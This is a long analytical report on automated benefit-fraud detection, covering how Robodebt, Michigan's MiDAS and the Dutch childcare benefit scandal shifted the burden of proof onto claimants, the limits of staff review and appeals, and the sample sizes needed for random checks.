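Equal precision across groups makes the best use of investigators' time, and an agency can roughly achieve it by applying one threshold to a well-calibrated score. Equal false positive rates, which Amsterdam sought for its own welfare model, usually require a different threshold for each group. The agency must then record each person's group and treat people with the same score differently, which may itself be unlawful discrimination.

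Random selection gives everyone the same chance of a check. In notes from a meeting of its ethics committee, Cnaf (2025) records that the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, has since 2017 urged governments to abandon targeting and choose cases at random, or at least to justify any targeting very rigorously. But random checks find few ineligible people when such people are rare. Checking 5% of people at random finds 5% of the ineligible ones, while the software in the example finds 90%.

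Better evidence reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. At 90% precision, the false positive rates in the example would be 0.2% and 0.4%. Honest members of the second group would still be flagged twice as often, but the difference would be only two people in every thousand.

The agency can also reduce the difference in base rates. Since March 2025 France has filled in claimants' quarterly income declarations with figures from employers and other agencies, and Cnaf expects this to cut overpayments considerably. This should mostly help low-paid workers with changing wages, the people Cnaf has been sending inspectors to visit because of their scores.

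## How the burden of proof was reversed

When the French agency fills in a claimant's income declaration, it establishes the facts itself. In Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, officials left the people they suspected to establish the facts, and decided against those who could not. A wrong flag could then lead to a wrong finding without any official having to show that the person owed money.

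### Who normally has to prove what

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is insufficient, and the standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. In a criminal trial for benefit fraud, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant made a false statement and meant to deceive. The defendant can stay silent, and silence alone is not normally enough to convict.

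Most cases never reach a criminal court. An official decides under administrative law whether a debt exists, usually by the civil standard of "more likely than not". A person applying for a benefit normally has to show that she qualifies, but an agency trying to recover money normally has to show that it overpaid her. In American unemployment insurance, a state must investigate before it declares an overpayment, and until it decides otherwise it "presumes the claimant's continued eligibility", according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Requirements to Protect Individual Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention* (2015). Australian law was similar. Townsend told the Law Society Journal that Centrelink, the country's benefits office, had to be satisfied that a person had wrongly received the benefit in the fortnight in question.

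Lawyers rarely put numbers on these standards, so the figures here are rough. "More likely than not" means a probability above 50%. The old English maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer implies that guilt must be at least 91% likely. A flag from the software in the earlier example is correct 27% of the time, so it meets neither standard.

A finding of fraud by a benefits agency falls between the two systems because it brings a punishment without a criminal trial. Gilman notes that poor Americans have no right to a lawyer in these proceedings, although prosecutors can use the result against them in a criminal case. Some states require more of their staff to make up for this. Massachusetts guidance, published by Mass Legal Services, requires officials to "clearly substantiate" such findings and determine how far agency or claimant error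 caused the overpayment.

### Robodebt's payslips

Under Robodebt, the department sent people an income figure for a period that might not match the months they had worked. According to extracts from the Royal Commission's report reprinted by Self-Employed Australia, recipients had "the onus placed on them to provide details to contradict it". If they did not, the system automatically raised a debt based on averaged income, and they faced an additional 10% penalty.

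To contradict the figure, people often needed payslips or bank statements from several years earlier. The department could have demanded these records itself, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out, but someone who had worked in a café that had since closed had no power to do so. The department sent notices in large numbers from September 2016 and covered periods back to July 2010, so the oldest payslips people needed were more than six years old.

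In the same year, Parliament removed a six-year limit on court proceedings to recover benefit debts. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends restoring the limit because there is no reason to treat benefit recipients differently from other debtors. A time limit protects people who have thrown away their paperwork, especially when they have to produce the evidence.

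The department carried out about 1.15 million reviews under the scheme's three main versions, according to figures in the Australian Government's *Government Response*. It could do so many more than before because recipients now did the part that had taken officers the most time.

Other governments have made similar demands. EPIC reports that Illinois sent about 23,000 overpayment notices a year for food stamps and cash benefits, in cases going as far back as 1988. Many US families who received such notices could not remember the debt, and the deadline for an appeal had long passed. In India, according to reporting that Gilman cites, an algorithm wrongly recorded several thousand living people as dead and cut off pensions, and the pensioners then had to prove that they were entitled.

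### Michigan's questionnaires

Michigan went further than Australia and treated a failure to respond as fraud. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes the procedure in detail. The ruling allowed a lawsuit to continue and was not a final judgment, but the judge had testimony and the agency's files to draw on.

When MiDAS found a discrepancy between an employer's records and a claim, it issued a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic messages and 14 if they used the post. If no answer came in time, the agency found that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally misled it. This rule was part of the agency's "logic trees", the fixed sequences of questions that led to each decision. Staff used the same logic trees, so the rule also applied when a person decided the case.

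According to the court record, the agency emailed at least some claimants to say that they had a message, and it mailed forms to those who had asked for paper. But the emails were generic, and many recipients had stopped claiming benefits long before and had little reason to look. Gilman, relying on an earlier ruling in the same lawsuit, writes that the agency sent no emails or letters telling people to check their online accounts.

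MiDAS also found intentional fraud when a claimant answered but chose certain multiple-choice options, even if she had indicated that she did not mean to give false information.

The consulting firm CSG had suggested that the agency cut down the answers on the form that led to a finding of no fraud, such as the option to say that an overpayment resulted from a mistake. It also wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalty seemed too harsh. But CSG recommended protections too. The form should make clear that it was about fraud, state the sums at stake and not give the impression that answering was voluntary, and an examiner should review the computer's recommendation. The agency's new form had multiple-choice answers that MiDAS could process easily, but it left out the facts behind the accusation and the old form's warning that failing to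 respond would lead to a finding of fraud.

CSG also recommended averaging a claimant's earnings when the employer had not responded and the claimant had supplied no credible figures, so an employer's failure to respond could hurt the claimant.

A fraud finding brought a penalty of twice the overpayment, or four times if the overpayment was $500 or more. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff, had received $7,095, and the agency added a penalty of $28,380. The federal minimum is 15%, according to Ballotpedia's *Unemployment insurance fraud in Michigan*, or $1,064 in her case. Gilman reports that the penalties Michigan collected rose from $3 million a year to $69 million. In its notices, the agency explained why it thought it had overpaid someone but not why it thought the person had lied, so claimants had no specific accusation to answer.

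### A whole year's childcare benefit

Until 2011 the Dutch tax authority could check childcare claims only after it had paid them, sometimes five years later. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes how a family could lose the whole year's benefit because a signature was missing or a parent had not paid part of her own share of the bill, even though the money had already gone to the childcare provider.

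Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The benefit covers 90%, or €10,800, leaving her to pay €1,200, but she pays only €1,000. The provider has received €11,800, and 90% of that is €10,620, so a proportionate correction would be €180. Under the tax authority's "all or nothing" approach, she had to repay all €10,800, sixty times as much. The benefit was largest for the poorest parents, so they generally faced the largest debts.

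The law did not require the tax authority to set the benefit at zero when a parent had not paid her share. In 2009 the authority asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could do so. He advised that it could reduce the benefit instead and should judge each case on its merits, but he called the strict reading "arguable". The authority chose the strict reading because it regarded these parents as committing fraud. It later applied the same rule to administrative errors, and the highest administrative court accepted the practice until October 2019.

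Parliament had also left officials little room to make exceptions. In 2004 the Council of State's advisers recommended a hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, arguing that the authority had to process claims mechanically and that exceptions would disrupt this.

A second inquiry, by the Dutch House of Representatives, reached similar conclusions about the wider benefits system. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law", 2024) concluded that the legislature had made individuals responsible for the risks of complicated rules and that officials had classified mistakes as fraud. It also blamed the financial incentive created when departments justified spending on checks by the money they expected to recover. The tax authority, for example, received €25 million for extra checks on benefits and had to make it back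 every year by reducing wrongly awarded payments.

### Suspicion by group

From 2013 a special team investigated childcare agencies that it suspected of organising fraud. The tax authority then stopped payments to all the parents who used such an agency, sometimes without warning, before it had looked into any of them individually.

Officials justified this with a rule of thumb that 80% of these parents were in the wrong. The 2020 inquiry found no figures to support it. Even if the ratio was right, officials knew that one in five of the families they were cutting off was innocent. In 2015 senior officials listed this "dilemma" as something to raise with politicians, but it later disappeared from the list, and the minister responsible could not remember hearing of it.

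In the best-known case, CAF 11, the authority continued its intensive checks on parents even though investigators and prosecutors had concluded that there was no evidence of fraud at the childcare organisation. It could demand that parents repay several years of benefits over a single missing document. The National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, pointed out in 2017 that the authority was legally obliged to give parents a second chance to send documents. The authority did not do so for everyone until 2020.

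Another ministry planned to force poorly run childminding agencies out of business by stopping the benefits of parents whose records contained errors. The plan called these people "parents committing fraud", although it also stated that most agencies had inaccurate contracts or timesheets, so a parent could be labelled a fraudster because of an agency's bad paperwork.

### The label "intent or gross negligence"

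Parents who could not repay at once could normally ask for a personal payment plan. The tax authority set a monthly amount they could afford and stopped asking for payments after two years, though it could deduct the remaining debt from benefits and tax refunds for another three. If officials thought the debt probably resulted from intent or gross negligence, they refused the plan, and the parent had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments. The mother in the example would have to pay €450 a month. If parents fell behind, the authority could seize their cars or force the sale of their homes. Some could not get debt counselling because of the label of intent or gross negligence.

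Between 2012 and 2019 the authority labelled some 25,000 to 35,000 people in this way. It refused about two-thirds of the requests for personal plans for this reason, often without a second official reviewing the decision. A common reason for the label was that a parent had reported late that her child had left childcare. In February 2016 officials proposed applying the label automatically to any parent who owed more than €3,000, to clear a backlog of 7,000 requests. The 2020 inquiry could not establish whether anyone did this.

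A later random check found that 94% of the labels were unjustified by current criteria. A label counted as unjustified if officials had no clear evidence of intent, had not properly recorded the reason, or had not told the parent what it was, so the figure is not the share of parents who were honest. It does show that officials hardly ever had a documented case for a label that could keep a family poor for years.

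### What failing to answer does to the numbers

Of every 1,000 flags from the software with 27% precision, 269 are on ineligible people and 731 are on people entitled to their money. If the agency makes a finding against anyone who does not disprove the charge, the share of wrong findings depends on how many of the 731 fail to disprove it, because none of the 269 can.

| Eligible people who fail to disprove the charge | Wrong findings | Wrong share of all findings |
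|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37 | 12% |
| 10% | 73 | 21% |
| 30% | 219 | 45% |
| 50% | 366 | 58% |

The accuracy of the findings now depends on how well innocent people handle the paperwork needed to clear themselves. At least 96% of the wrongly flagged people would have to clear themselves for 90% of the findings to be right.

Silence is probably some evidence of ineligibility, because people with something to hide are less likely to answer, but the effect can be small. Suppose 60% of the ineligible people and 30% of the eligible ones stay silent. Silence then doubles the odds of ineligibility, but only 42% of the silent people are ineligible, which is still short of "more likely than not". With flags this weak, ineligible people would have to be about 2.7 times as likely as eligible people to stay silent for that share to pass 50%.

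How strongly silence suggests fraud depends on why people don't respond. When HMRC stopped Child Benefit, a family still in Britain had good reason to get in touch. Former claimants in Michigan had no payment to lose, and honest people who no longer used their accounts were as likely to miss the message as dishonest ones. Their silence was almost no evidence of fraud, yet Michigan's agency treated it as an admission.

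### Who does not answer

The five plaintiffs in the Michigan case gave several ordinary reasons for leaving questionnaires unanswered. Kristen Mendyk and Michelle Davison said they had moved before the forms arrived. Davison later gave the agency her new address by telephone, but it sent her a fraud finding without resending the questionnaire. Hyon Pak answered three forms in 2012, then received two more that he took for duplicates and ignored. Two years later the agency issued a fraud finding, which it eventually reversed. Khadija Cole insisted she had received nothing. Cahoo admitted she sometimes deleted the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits.

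Some of them were partly at fault. Mendyk accepted that she had mistakenly misreported her wages and should have kept her address up to date. During bankruptcy proceedings, she and Cole both signed settlements admitting fraud. These admissions are hard to interpret. The agency had billed Mendyk $32,748 and she settled for $6,793.70, so even an innocent person would have had reason to sign.

The Royal Commission's recommendations name other groups who struggle to respond, including people who move often, live in remote areas, lack access to technology or cannot use it well. Illness can keep someone from opening letters, and a person who reads the language poorly may not realise that a form is an accusation. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) reports that people in the Netherlands who had trouble with forms had less help after budget cuts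 and the move to digital services. Many of these difficulties are also reasons people need benefits, so penalising people for not responding does the most harm to those the payments are for.

### Where a duty to inform ends

Agencies rely on claimants' duties because claimants know things the agency may learn only months later, such as when a child left childcare or which weeks they worked. It is reasonable to require people to report changes, keep their address current and answer questions, and to impose some consequence when they do not.

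The U.S. Department of Labor distinguishes a claimant's duty to provide information from a reversed burden of proof. A state may require information from a claimant if it has reliable evidence of a problem. If she ignores the request after a fair warning, the state may stop her current payments until she replies. But her silence does not show that earlier payments were wrong. To demand those back, the state must have enough evidence, and a match in a second database does not count as independent confirmation. It must also make reasonable attempts to reach her, by email or telephone if it has the details. If the employer has supplied sufficient weekly figures, the state can establish an ordinary overpayment without her reply. Before the state finds fraud, a member of staff must always judge whether the claimant is credible and what she intended.

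These rules leave gaps. A state can set a response period as short as seven days, and avoiding a fraud accusation is little help to a person whose payments stop while she is in hospital. The rules also give the agency little leverage over former claimants, who have no current payments to lose, but it can usually get information from their employers, as Australian officers did before Robodebt.

One way to tell whether an agency has shifted the burden of proof to a claimant is to suppose that its letter to her was lost in the post. If the evidence on file would still support the finding, she has only missed a chance to rebut it. Otherwise, the agency was relying on her silence, and the burden had moved to her. Most of the Robodebt debts based on averaging fail this test, as do Michigan's automatic findings of fraud.

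The test is harder to apply when only the claimant knows the facts. An agency that suspects an undeclared partner or cash earnings may have no employer or bank to ask. It can reasonably give some weight to a refusal to answer if it already has specific evidence, such as a partner's post arriving at the address, and knows the claimant received the question. A refusal adds less when the evidence behind the question is weaker, and a risk score alone gives the claimant nothing specific to answer.

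## Why staff reviews and appeals did not stop the errors

Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands all gave people a right of appeal, and in some cases an official looked at the file first, but tens of thousands of errors still got through. Staff had little time and often no better evidence than the software, and most accused people never appealed. When somebody won an appeal, the agency usually corrected that one case and carried on as before.

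### Michigan with and without staff

Michigan later re-examined tens of thousands of its own fraud findings, and its figures give some idea of what staff review achieved. In many cases the software had made the finding alone. In others, the software had identified the case and agency staff had then contacted the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017).

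The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency first reviewed the fraud findings that its software had made alone. By January 2017 it had overturned 20,965 of 22,427, according to the Associated Press (2017). By May it had also reviewed 14,454 findings in which staff had played a part, and had reversed 6,872. The agency published final figures that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (MIRS News Service, 2017) gives the combined result, with nearly 70% of fraud cases overturned.

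| Fraud findings reviewed | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone, by January 2017 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Staff involved, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Software alone, final | 40,195 | 85% |
| Staff involved, final | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both, final | 62,784 | 70% |

In the final figures, findings with staff involvement failed about half as often as findings by software alone. Human review may not be the reason, because the two sets of cases may have differed from the start. The software often decided alone when a claimant had not answered its questionnaire, whereas the staff cases involved some contact, so investigators may have had stronger cases.

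Of the findings that staff had a hand in, 44% failed when rechecked, and two extreme explanations fit the figures equally well. If investigators received the same mixture of cases as the software decided alone, the agency could not support 85 of every 100 accusations. To bring the failure rate down to 44%, investigators must have dropped about 73 of those 85 and let 12 through, so review would have caught 86% of the wrong accusations. If investigators instead received better cases and dropped nothing, review caught none. The published totals leave out the accusations that investigators dropped, so nobody can tell from them which explanation is closer to the truth.

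In most reversals, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said, people had received benefits they should not have had but had not intended to commit fraud. Among the staff cases reviewed by May 2017, averaged wages were the main reason for reversal. Two other reasons the agency reported suggest problems with the original review. In 15% of the reversals, about 1,030 cases, reviewers reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5%, about 515 cases, the agency had the information on file but had received it after making its decision. Another call or a check of late mail might have prevented more than 1,500 of these fraud findings.

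In a review covering 49,910 people, Michigan's agency could not support 70% of the fraud findings. That is a terrible record, but it measures unsupported accusations of fraud, not the share of people who owed nothing. The widely repeated figure of 93% covers only the 22,427 software-only findings that the agency checked first. If all of these belong to the final total of 40,195, the agency reversed about 74% of the software-only findings it checked later. People often apply the 93% to all 40,000 or so accusations. That claim spread through headlines such as the one on Michigan Public's *State review*, which applied the figure to the state's fraud findings in general, although the article explained that the state had reviewed only some of the cases.

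### What reviewers do with a flag

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by an international group of experts, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and when they already had a favourable view of AI. Benefit officers may also find it harder to correct a system than to agree with it. An officer can usually confirm a flag by accepting what is on the screen, but to clear one she may need to telephone an employer and write down her reasons.

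The bias is not universal. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four that found none tested experts on tasks from their own work. Five of those that found it used paid online workers, who had no stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment with cadets from the United States Military Academy and members of the public, 9% of the public followed incorrect advice from an algorithm but only 3.9% of the cadets did. About 45% of each group showed the opposite fault, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm (algorithm aversion). Professional training may therefore reduce blind trust without making people better at recognising good advice.

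The experiments in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* come closer to the work of a benefits office. Participants received the same prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and the researchers found no sign that people deferred more to the algorithm. In one experiment, 904 participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. In another, 1,345 civil servants showed no such pattern, but they took part shortly after the Dutch childcare scandal, which may have made them more cautious. Because the experiments compare trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert, an official who accepted all advice from both would show no automation bias on this measure and would still confirm every wrong flag.

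The strongest evidence that staff can use a score well comes from a field trial. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave child protection workers an algorithm's predictions while they decided which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk without following the predictions mechanically, and Grimon and Mills estimate that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. But these workers were choosing whom to investigate, and their choices did not directly require anyone to pay back money. They could also use whatever else they knew about a family.

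Researchers have studied fraud examiners less. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) argues that relying too much on a risk score is a predictable result of working under pressure, and that agencies should test both the score's accuracy and how examiners use it. The OECD's *Future directions for BPA* also calls for research on how civil servants can use AI safely. *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* simulates a welfare office to explore how a heavy workload, condensed information and the timing of an algorithm's advice could turn review into a formality. The simulation used four language models as reviewers, so it shows how this could happen but not how often it happens with people.

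Automation bias can't fully explain the errors in the Michigan cases that staff handled. Investigators had to follow the same rules as the software, so even an unbiased investigator could have reached the same wrong answer.

### How long a reviewer has

Agencies seldom publish how long staff spend on each flag, but the number of cases limits that time. Between October 2013 and March 2015 Michigan issued 60,324 decisions finding intentional misrepresentation, or about 160 every working day, according to state auditors' figures in *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases* (Gerdes, 2016), a collection of materials for lawyers. Spending an hour on each would have occupied roughly 20 full-time examiners, and more if they had also reviewed the flags that did not lead to such a decision. The agency could have afforded this, since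 its penalty income had reached tens of millions of dollars a year.

An agency can claim that a human checks every case and still give that person too little time to find errors. Australia sent 20,000 notices a week at the height of Robodebt. Spending an hour checking each one would have taken more than 500 full-time officers. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken about 90, but ten minutes is not long enough to obtain old payslips from an employer.

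### Why so few people appealed

About 7% of Michigan's fraud findings from this period went to an appeal, based on 4,955 cases resolved through appeals and 62,784 reviewed cases that nobody had appealed.

Luke Shaefer and Steve Gray of the University of Michigan explained much of this in a May 2015 memo to the U.S. Department of Labor, reprinted in Gerdes's collection. They wrote it after a surge in fraud cases at the legal project Gray ran. Former claimants often missed the agency's notices, so the 30 days for an appeal could run out before they knew of the accusation. Some learned of it only when the state was about to take their wages or tax refunds. A late appeal required a separate request showing good cause.

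People who knew of the finding faced other obstacles. The state provided free representation at hearings, but not to anyone accused of fraud. Claimants waited an average of 78 days for a judge to hear their case, the longest wait in the country, when the federal standard was 30. The backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

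One claimant, whom Shaefer and Gray call Barbara Hills, had reported her part-time wages every week. In 2014 the agency sent her ten findings of overpayment and ten of fraud over the same wages and demanded more than $60,000. She had to protest each of the 20 findings separately. At the hearing, the agency could produce no evidence of misrepresentation. After deciding the matter, the judge still had to read through the instructions and procedures for the other 19 findings.

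The state could take the money without waiting for an appeal. A 2011 law had raised the share of wages it could take from 20% to 50% and removed the need for a court order. Kevin Grifka, an electrician, says he never received the agency's first letter. The hearing office rejected his appeal because it was late, and the agency took $9,000 from his tax refunds for a supposed debt based on averaged wages.

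Some people who could not pay filed for bankruptcy, which normally cancels debts but not those arising from fraud. The agency then argued that its own finding of fraud was final because the debtor had not appealed in time. Several federal judges rejected this argument because the agency had never held a hearing. Shirley Horn, a lawyer whose paper is also in the collection, counted 752 such cases that the agency brought in eastern Michigan between May 2015 and September 2016. Of the 586 that had closed, 403 ended in a settlement and 126 in a judgment by default, and none had gone to trial. In the one case tried in the west of the state, the judge refused to treat the agency's finding as final. After hearing the evidence, he decided that the debtor had concealed a part-time job and held him liable for the full $39,400.

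### What an appeal rate measures

A low appeal rate does not necessarily mean that people accept an agency's decisions. In Michigan, the rate fell as the findings got worse. Shaefer and Gray calculated that people had filed an average of 8.4 appeals per hundred decisions over the two decades before 2014. In 2014, when the agency established five times its usual number of fraud cases, they filed 6.4 per hundred.

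The rate depends on how many people can appeal as well as on how many should. Two invented agencies illustrate this:

| | Careful agency | Careless agency |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong findings | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Share of wrongly accused people who appeal | 50% | 8% |
| Share of rightly accused people who appeal | 2% | 2% |
| Appeals | 680 | 620 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 74% | 90% |

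The careless agency makes seven times as many wrong findings as the other agency but receives fewer appeals, because its letters get lost and people miss its deadlines. The reversal rate, the share of reviewed or appealed findings that are overturned, is not much better than the number of appeals for telling the two agencies apart. Even if judges never make a mistake, the rate differs by only 16 percentage points, because most people who appeal at either agency have a good case.

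Michigan's judges upheld 8% of the fraud findings that reached them between October 2013 and March 2015, according to the state auditors. FOX 17 reported that they sided with the agency 21% of the time in other kinds of cases. These figures should have alarmed the agency, but they don't measure its error rate. A judge may dismiss a case because the agency has brought no evidence, and the people who appealed may have been those with the clearest proof of innocence. The agency says hearings often bring out facts it had not seen, which is partly true, but it had often made little effort to ask for them. It did not learn how many of its other findings it could not support until it reopened cases that nobody had appealed.

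### The Australian tribunal and the Federal Court

An appeal settles one person's case. It changes how the agency treats other people only if the decision binds the agency in later cases or the agency chooses to follow it. In Australia, neither happened for more than two years.

People who disputed a Robodebt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving tribunal member, decided in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt and that the burden of proof was on the benefits office. Other members also rejected averaged debts. The department did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, which published its decisions. First-level decisions stayed private and did not bind the department in other cases. A successful challenge therefore removed one person's debt,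 but the next person to receive a letter had no way of knowing that the tribunal had already rejected the method.

An agency can reasonably decide that a debt of a few thousand dollars is not worth an appeal, but that reason is weaker when the same legal point decides hundreds of thousands of other debts. The department should have appealed if it thought the tribunal was wrong, and otherwise stopped averaging.

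The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, could examine the whole scheme and did so in 2017. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled that investigation. She had concealed legal advice that the scheme was unlawful, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. The Ombudsman's report recommended improvements but did not declare averaging unlawful, and the government used it to defend the scheme.

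Going to court was slow too, partly because the government could end a case by conceding. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the department dropped the debt before the court could rule on averaging. Victoria Legal Aid, which had represented her, then brought a case for Deanna Amato, who had found out about her debt when the government took her tax refund. In November 2019 the government conceded that case and agreed to a court order declaring that the information the official had could not have shown that she owed the money. About a week earlier, it had announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone. Both came more than two and a half years after Carney's first decision.

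A class action followed in the name of Katherine Prygodicz, whom the government had chased twice for a debt of more than A$14,000, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of A$112 million on top of the refunds. The judge harshly criticised the scheme but saw too little evidence that senior officials had known it was unlawful. The Royal Commission then uncovered the 2014 legal advice, and the class's lawyers went back to court.

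SBS News (2026) reported that on 23 June 2026 Justice Jonathan Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. That averages A$3,800 each. AAP reported that the payments were due before the end of 2026 and that the government planned to exempt them from tax and from income tests for benefits.

The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the anti-corruption commission in July 2023. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate because the Royal Commission had already examined the facts. After hundreds of complaints, its inspector found that decision flawed because the commissioner had a conflict of interest. The anti-corruption commission opened an investigation in April 2025, and in March 2026 it published its findings that two people were corrupt, Mark Withnell of the Department of Human Services and Wilson. Neither will be prosecuted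 on the commission's evidence, because it can compel people to answer questions but a criminal court may not use their admissions against them. Monash Lens argues that ministers also escape too easily, because they can rely on their officials not having warned them.

### The Dutch court that agreed

Dutch parents faced a different problem from Australian claimants, whose individual wins did not help anyone else. For years the judicial division of the Council of State, the highest court for benefit cases, upheld the tax authority's "all or nothing" approach to childcare benefit, and each parent's defeat made the next parent's case harder.

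The authority had chosen that strict reading of the law, and the court accepted that no milder one was possible. Officials could then answer any criticism by citing the judgments. The 2020 parliamentary inquiry held the administrative judges partly responsible for the injustice.

On 23 October 2019 the court reversed its position and ruled that the authority could take account of the circumstances and reclaim a proportionate amount. Parliament had not changed the relevant law since the earlier rulings, so the court could have adopted this milder reading from the start. In a 2021 review of its own conduct, the court admitted that it had kept to the strict reading for too long. Consistent rulings help people predict outcomes, but the court had treated consistency as a reason not to look again at families who owed tens of thousands of euros over a missing payment of a few hundred.

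Since the end of 2020 the state has offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim. It has recognised more than 40,000 parents, and those it recognised wrongly can keep the money. Paying a fixed sum after a light check spares genuine victims from having to prove their case to the same government again, but it probably made such mistakes hard to avoid. Parents with larger losses can claim more, but the individual assessments this requires have been slow.

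### Michigan's class action

Michigan's judges could see that something was wrong but could do little about it. In February 2016 an administrative judge ruled that the state's unemployment agency had accused a man named Di Gregorio of fraud without identifying any false statement, and so had denied him due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. An appeals commission later ruled that the judge had exceeded his authority. Weeks after the judge's ruling, the agency sent Di Gregorio another demand, for $6,000, his wife said in InsuranceNewsNet's *Ruling awaited on class-action suit against UI Agency*.

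Grant Bauserman claimed benefits from September 2013 to March 2014, and in December 2014 the agency told him that he owed $19,910 for fraud. He protested in time. The hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015, before it had considered the evidence he had submitted. On 9 September he sued on behalf of everyone in his position. Three weeks later the agency declared its findings against him "null and void", and it later returned the money. The review reached the right answer, but it took nearly ten months, and the state took his refund in the meantime.

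The lawsuit lasted much longer. The state argued that the plaintiffs had sued too late, and in 2017 an appeals court agreed. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the six-month time limit ran from the day the state first took a person's property, not from the day of the finding. The ruling saved Bauserman's claim but ended another plaintiff's. According to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022), it also reduced the number of people who could receive a payment.

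The state also argued that people did not need damages because they could already correct a wrong finding by appealing under the unemployment law. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven judges disagreed. They reasoned that such an appeal challenges a decision about benefits, while the plaintiffs' complaint was that the state had taken their property without a fair procedure. People could therefore sue the state for money when it violated their constitutional rights and no adequate remedy existed. The three dissenters would not have allowed damages, and two of them argued that only the legislature may create such a remedy. That objection carries some weight, since the decision exposes the state to claims that no elected body has approved. But without damages, an agency loses almost nothing by taking people's money if it returns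 the money whenever somebody sues.

In October 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that about 3,200 people were sharing the money. That averages $6,250 each before legal fees. They were about one in sixteen of the people whose cases the agency had reviewed, though many of the others had never paid anything or had already received a refund.

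Pressure from outside the appeals system had changed the agency's practice earlier. Claimants and a trade union filed a federal lawsuit in April 2015, and in August the agency stopped letting its software make fraud findings alone. In January 2017 a federal judge approved an agreement that halted collection until staff had reviewed each case and sent the claimant a new notice, the Associated Press reported. The agency's collection practices remained in dispute. In May 2025 a state judge gave final approval to the $55 million settlement with claimants who alleged that the agency had taken back their pandemic benefits without notice (Ferguson, 2025, *Mich. Judge Gives Final OK To $55M Pandemic Aid Deal*).

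## Statistical safeguards: measuring errors and limiting them

An agency can measure its errors from the start, while a detection scheme is still small, and decide in advance how many it will accept. Michigan learned how often it was wrong only when it reopened old cases.

### Checking people at random

An agency that checks only the people its software flags learns nothing about the ineligible people the software missed. To learn about them, it needs to check a random control group, drawn from all its claimants, as thoroughly as it checks flagged cases. The share of the group found ineligible is an estimate of the base rate. The share of those ineligible people whom the software had flagged is an estimate of its sensitivity.

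The randomly checked group has to be large enough to distinguish between the rates of ineligibility that matter. In the earlier example, where software flags 90% of ineligible people and 5% of eligible ones, precision is 27% if 2% of claimants are ineligible but only 15% if 1% are. With 200 random checks, the agency would expect to find 4 ineligible people at the higher rate and 2 at the lower, and at either rate it would find exactly 3 nearly one time in five. With 1,000 checks, it would expect to find 20 or 10. If it concluded that the rate was 2% when it found 16 or more, and 1% otherwise, it would be wrong about 5% of the time when the true rate was 1% and about 15% of the time when it was 2%.

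A standard formula gives the number of checks *n* needed to tell a rate *p* from a higher rate *q* with those two risks of error:

*n* = (1.64 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 1.04 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)))² / (*q* − *p*)²

Telling a rate of 1% from a rate of 2% takes about 950 checks. Detecting the same difference between two groups of claimants, or between two years of the same benefit, takes about 2,100 checks in each group or year, because both rates are then uncertain. The total number of claimants hardly matters, so a benefit with seven million recipients needs about as many checks as one with 100,000.

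Measuring how many ineligible people the software misses takes more checks. Of the 20 ineligible people in a sample of 1,000, the software would typically have flagged 18 and missed 2, but 20 people are too few for a precise estimate of its sensitivity. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points, the agency would need a random sample containing about 140 ineligible people, which would take around 7,000 checks.

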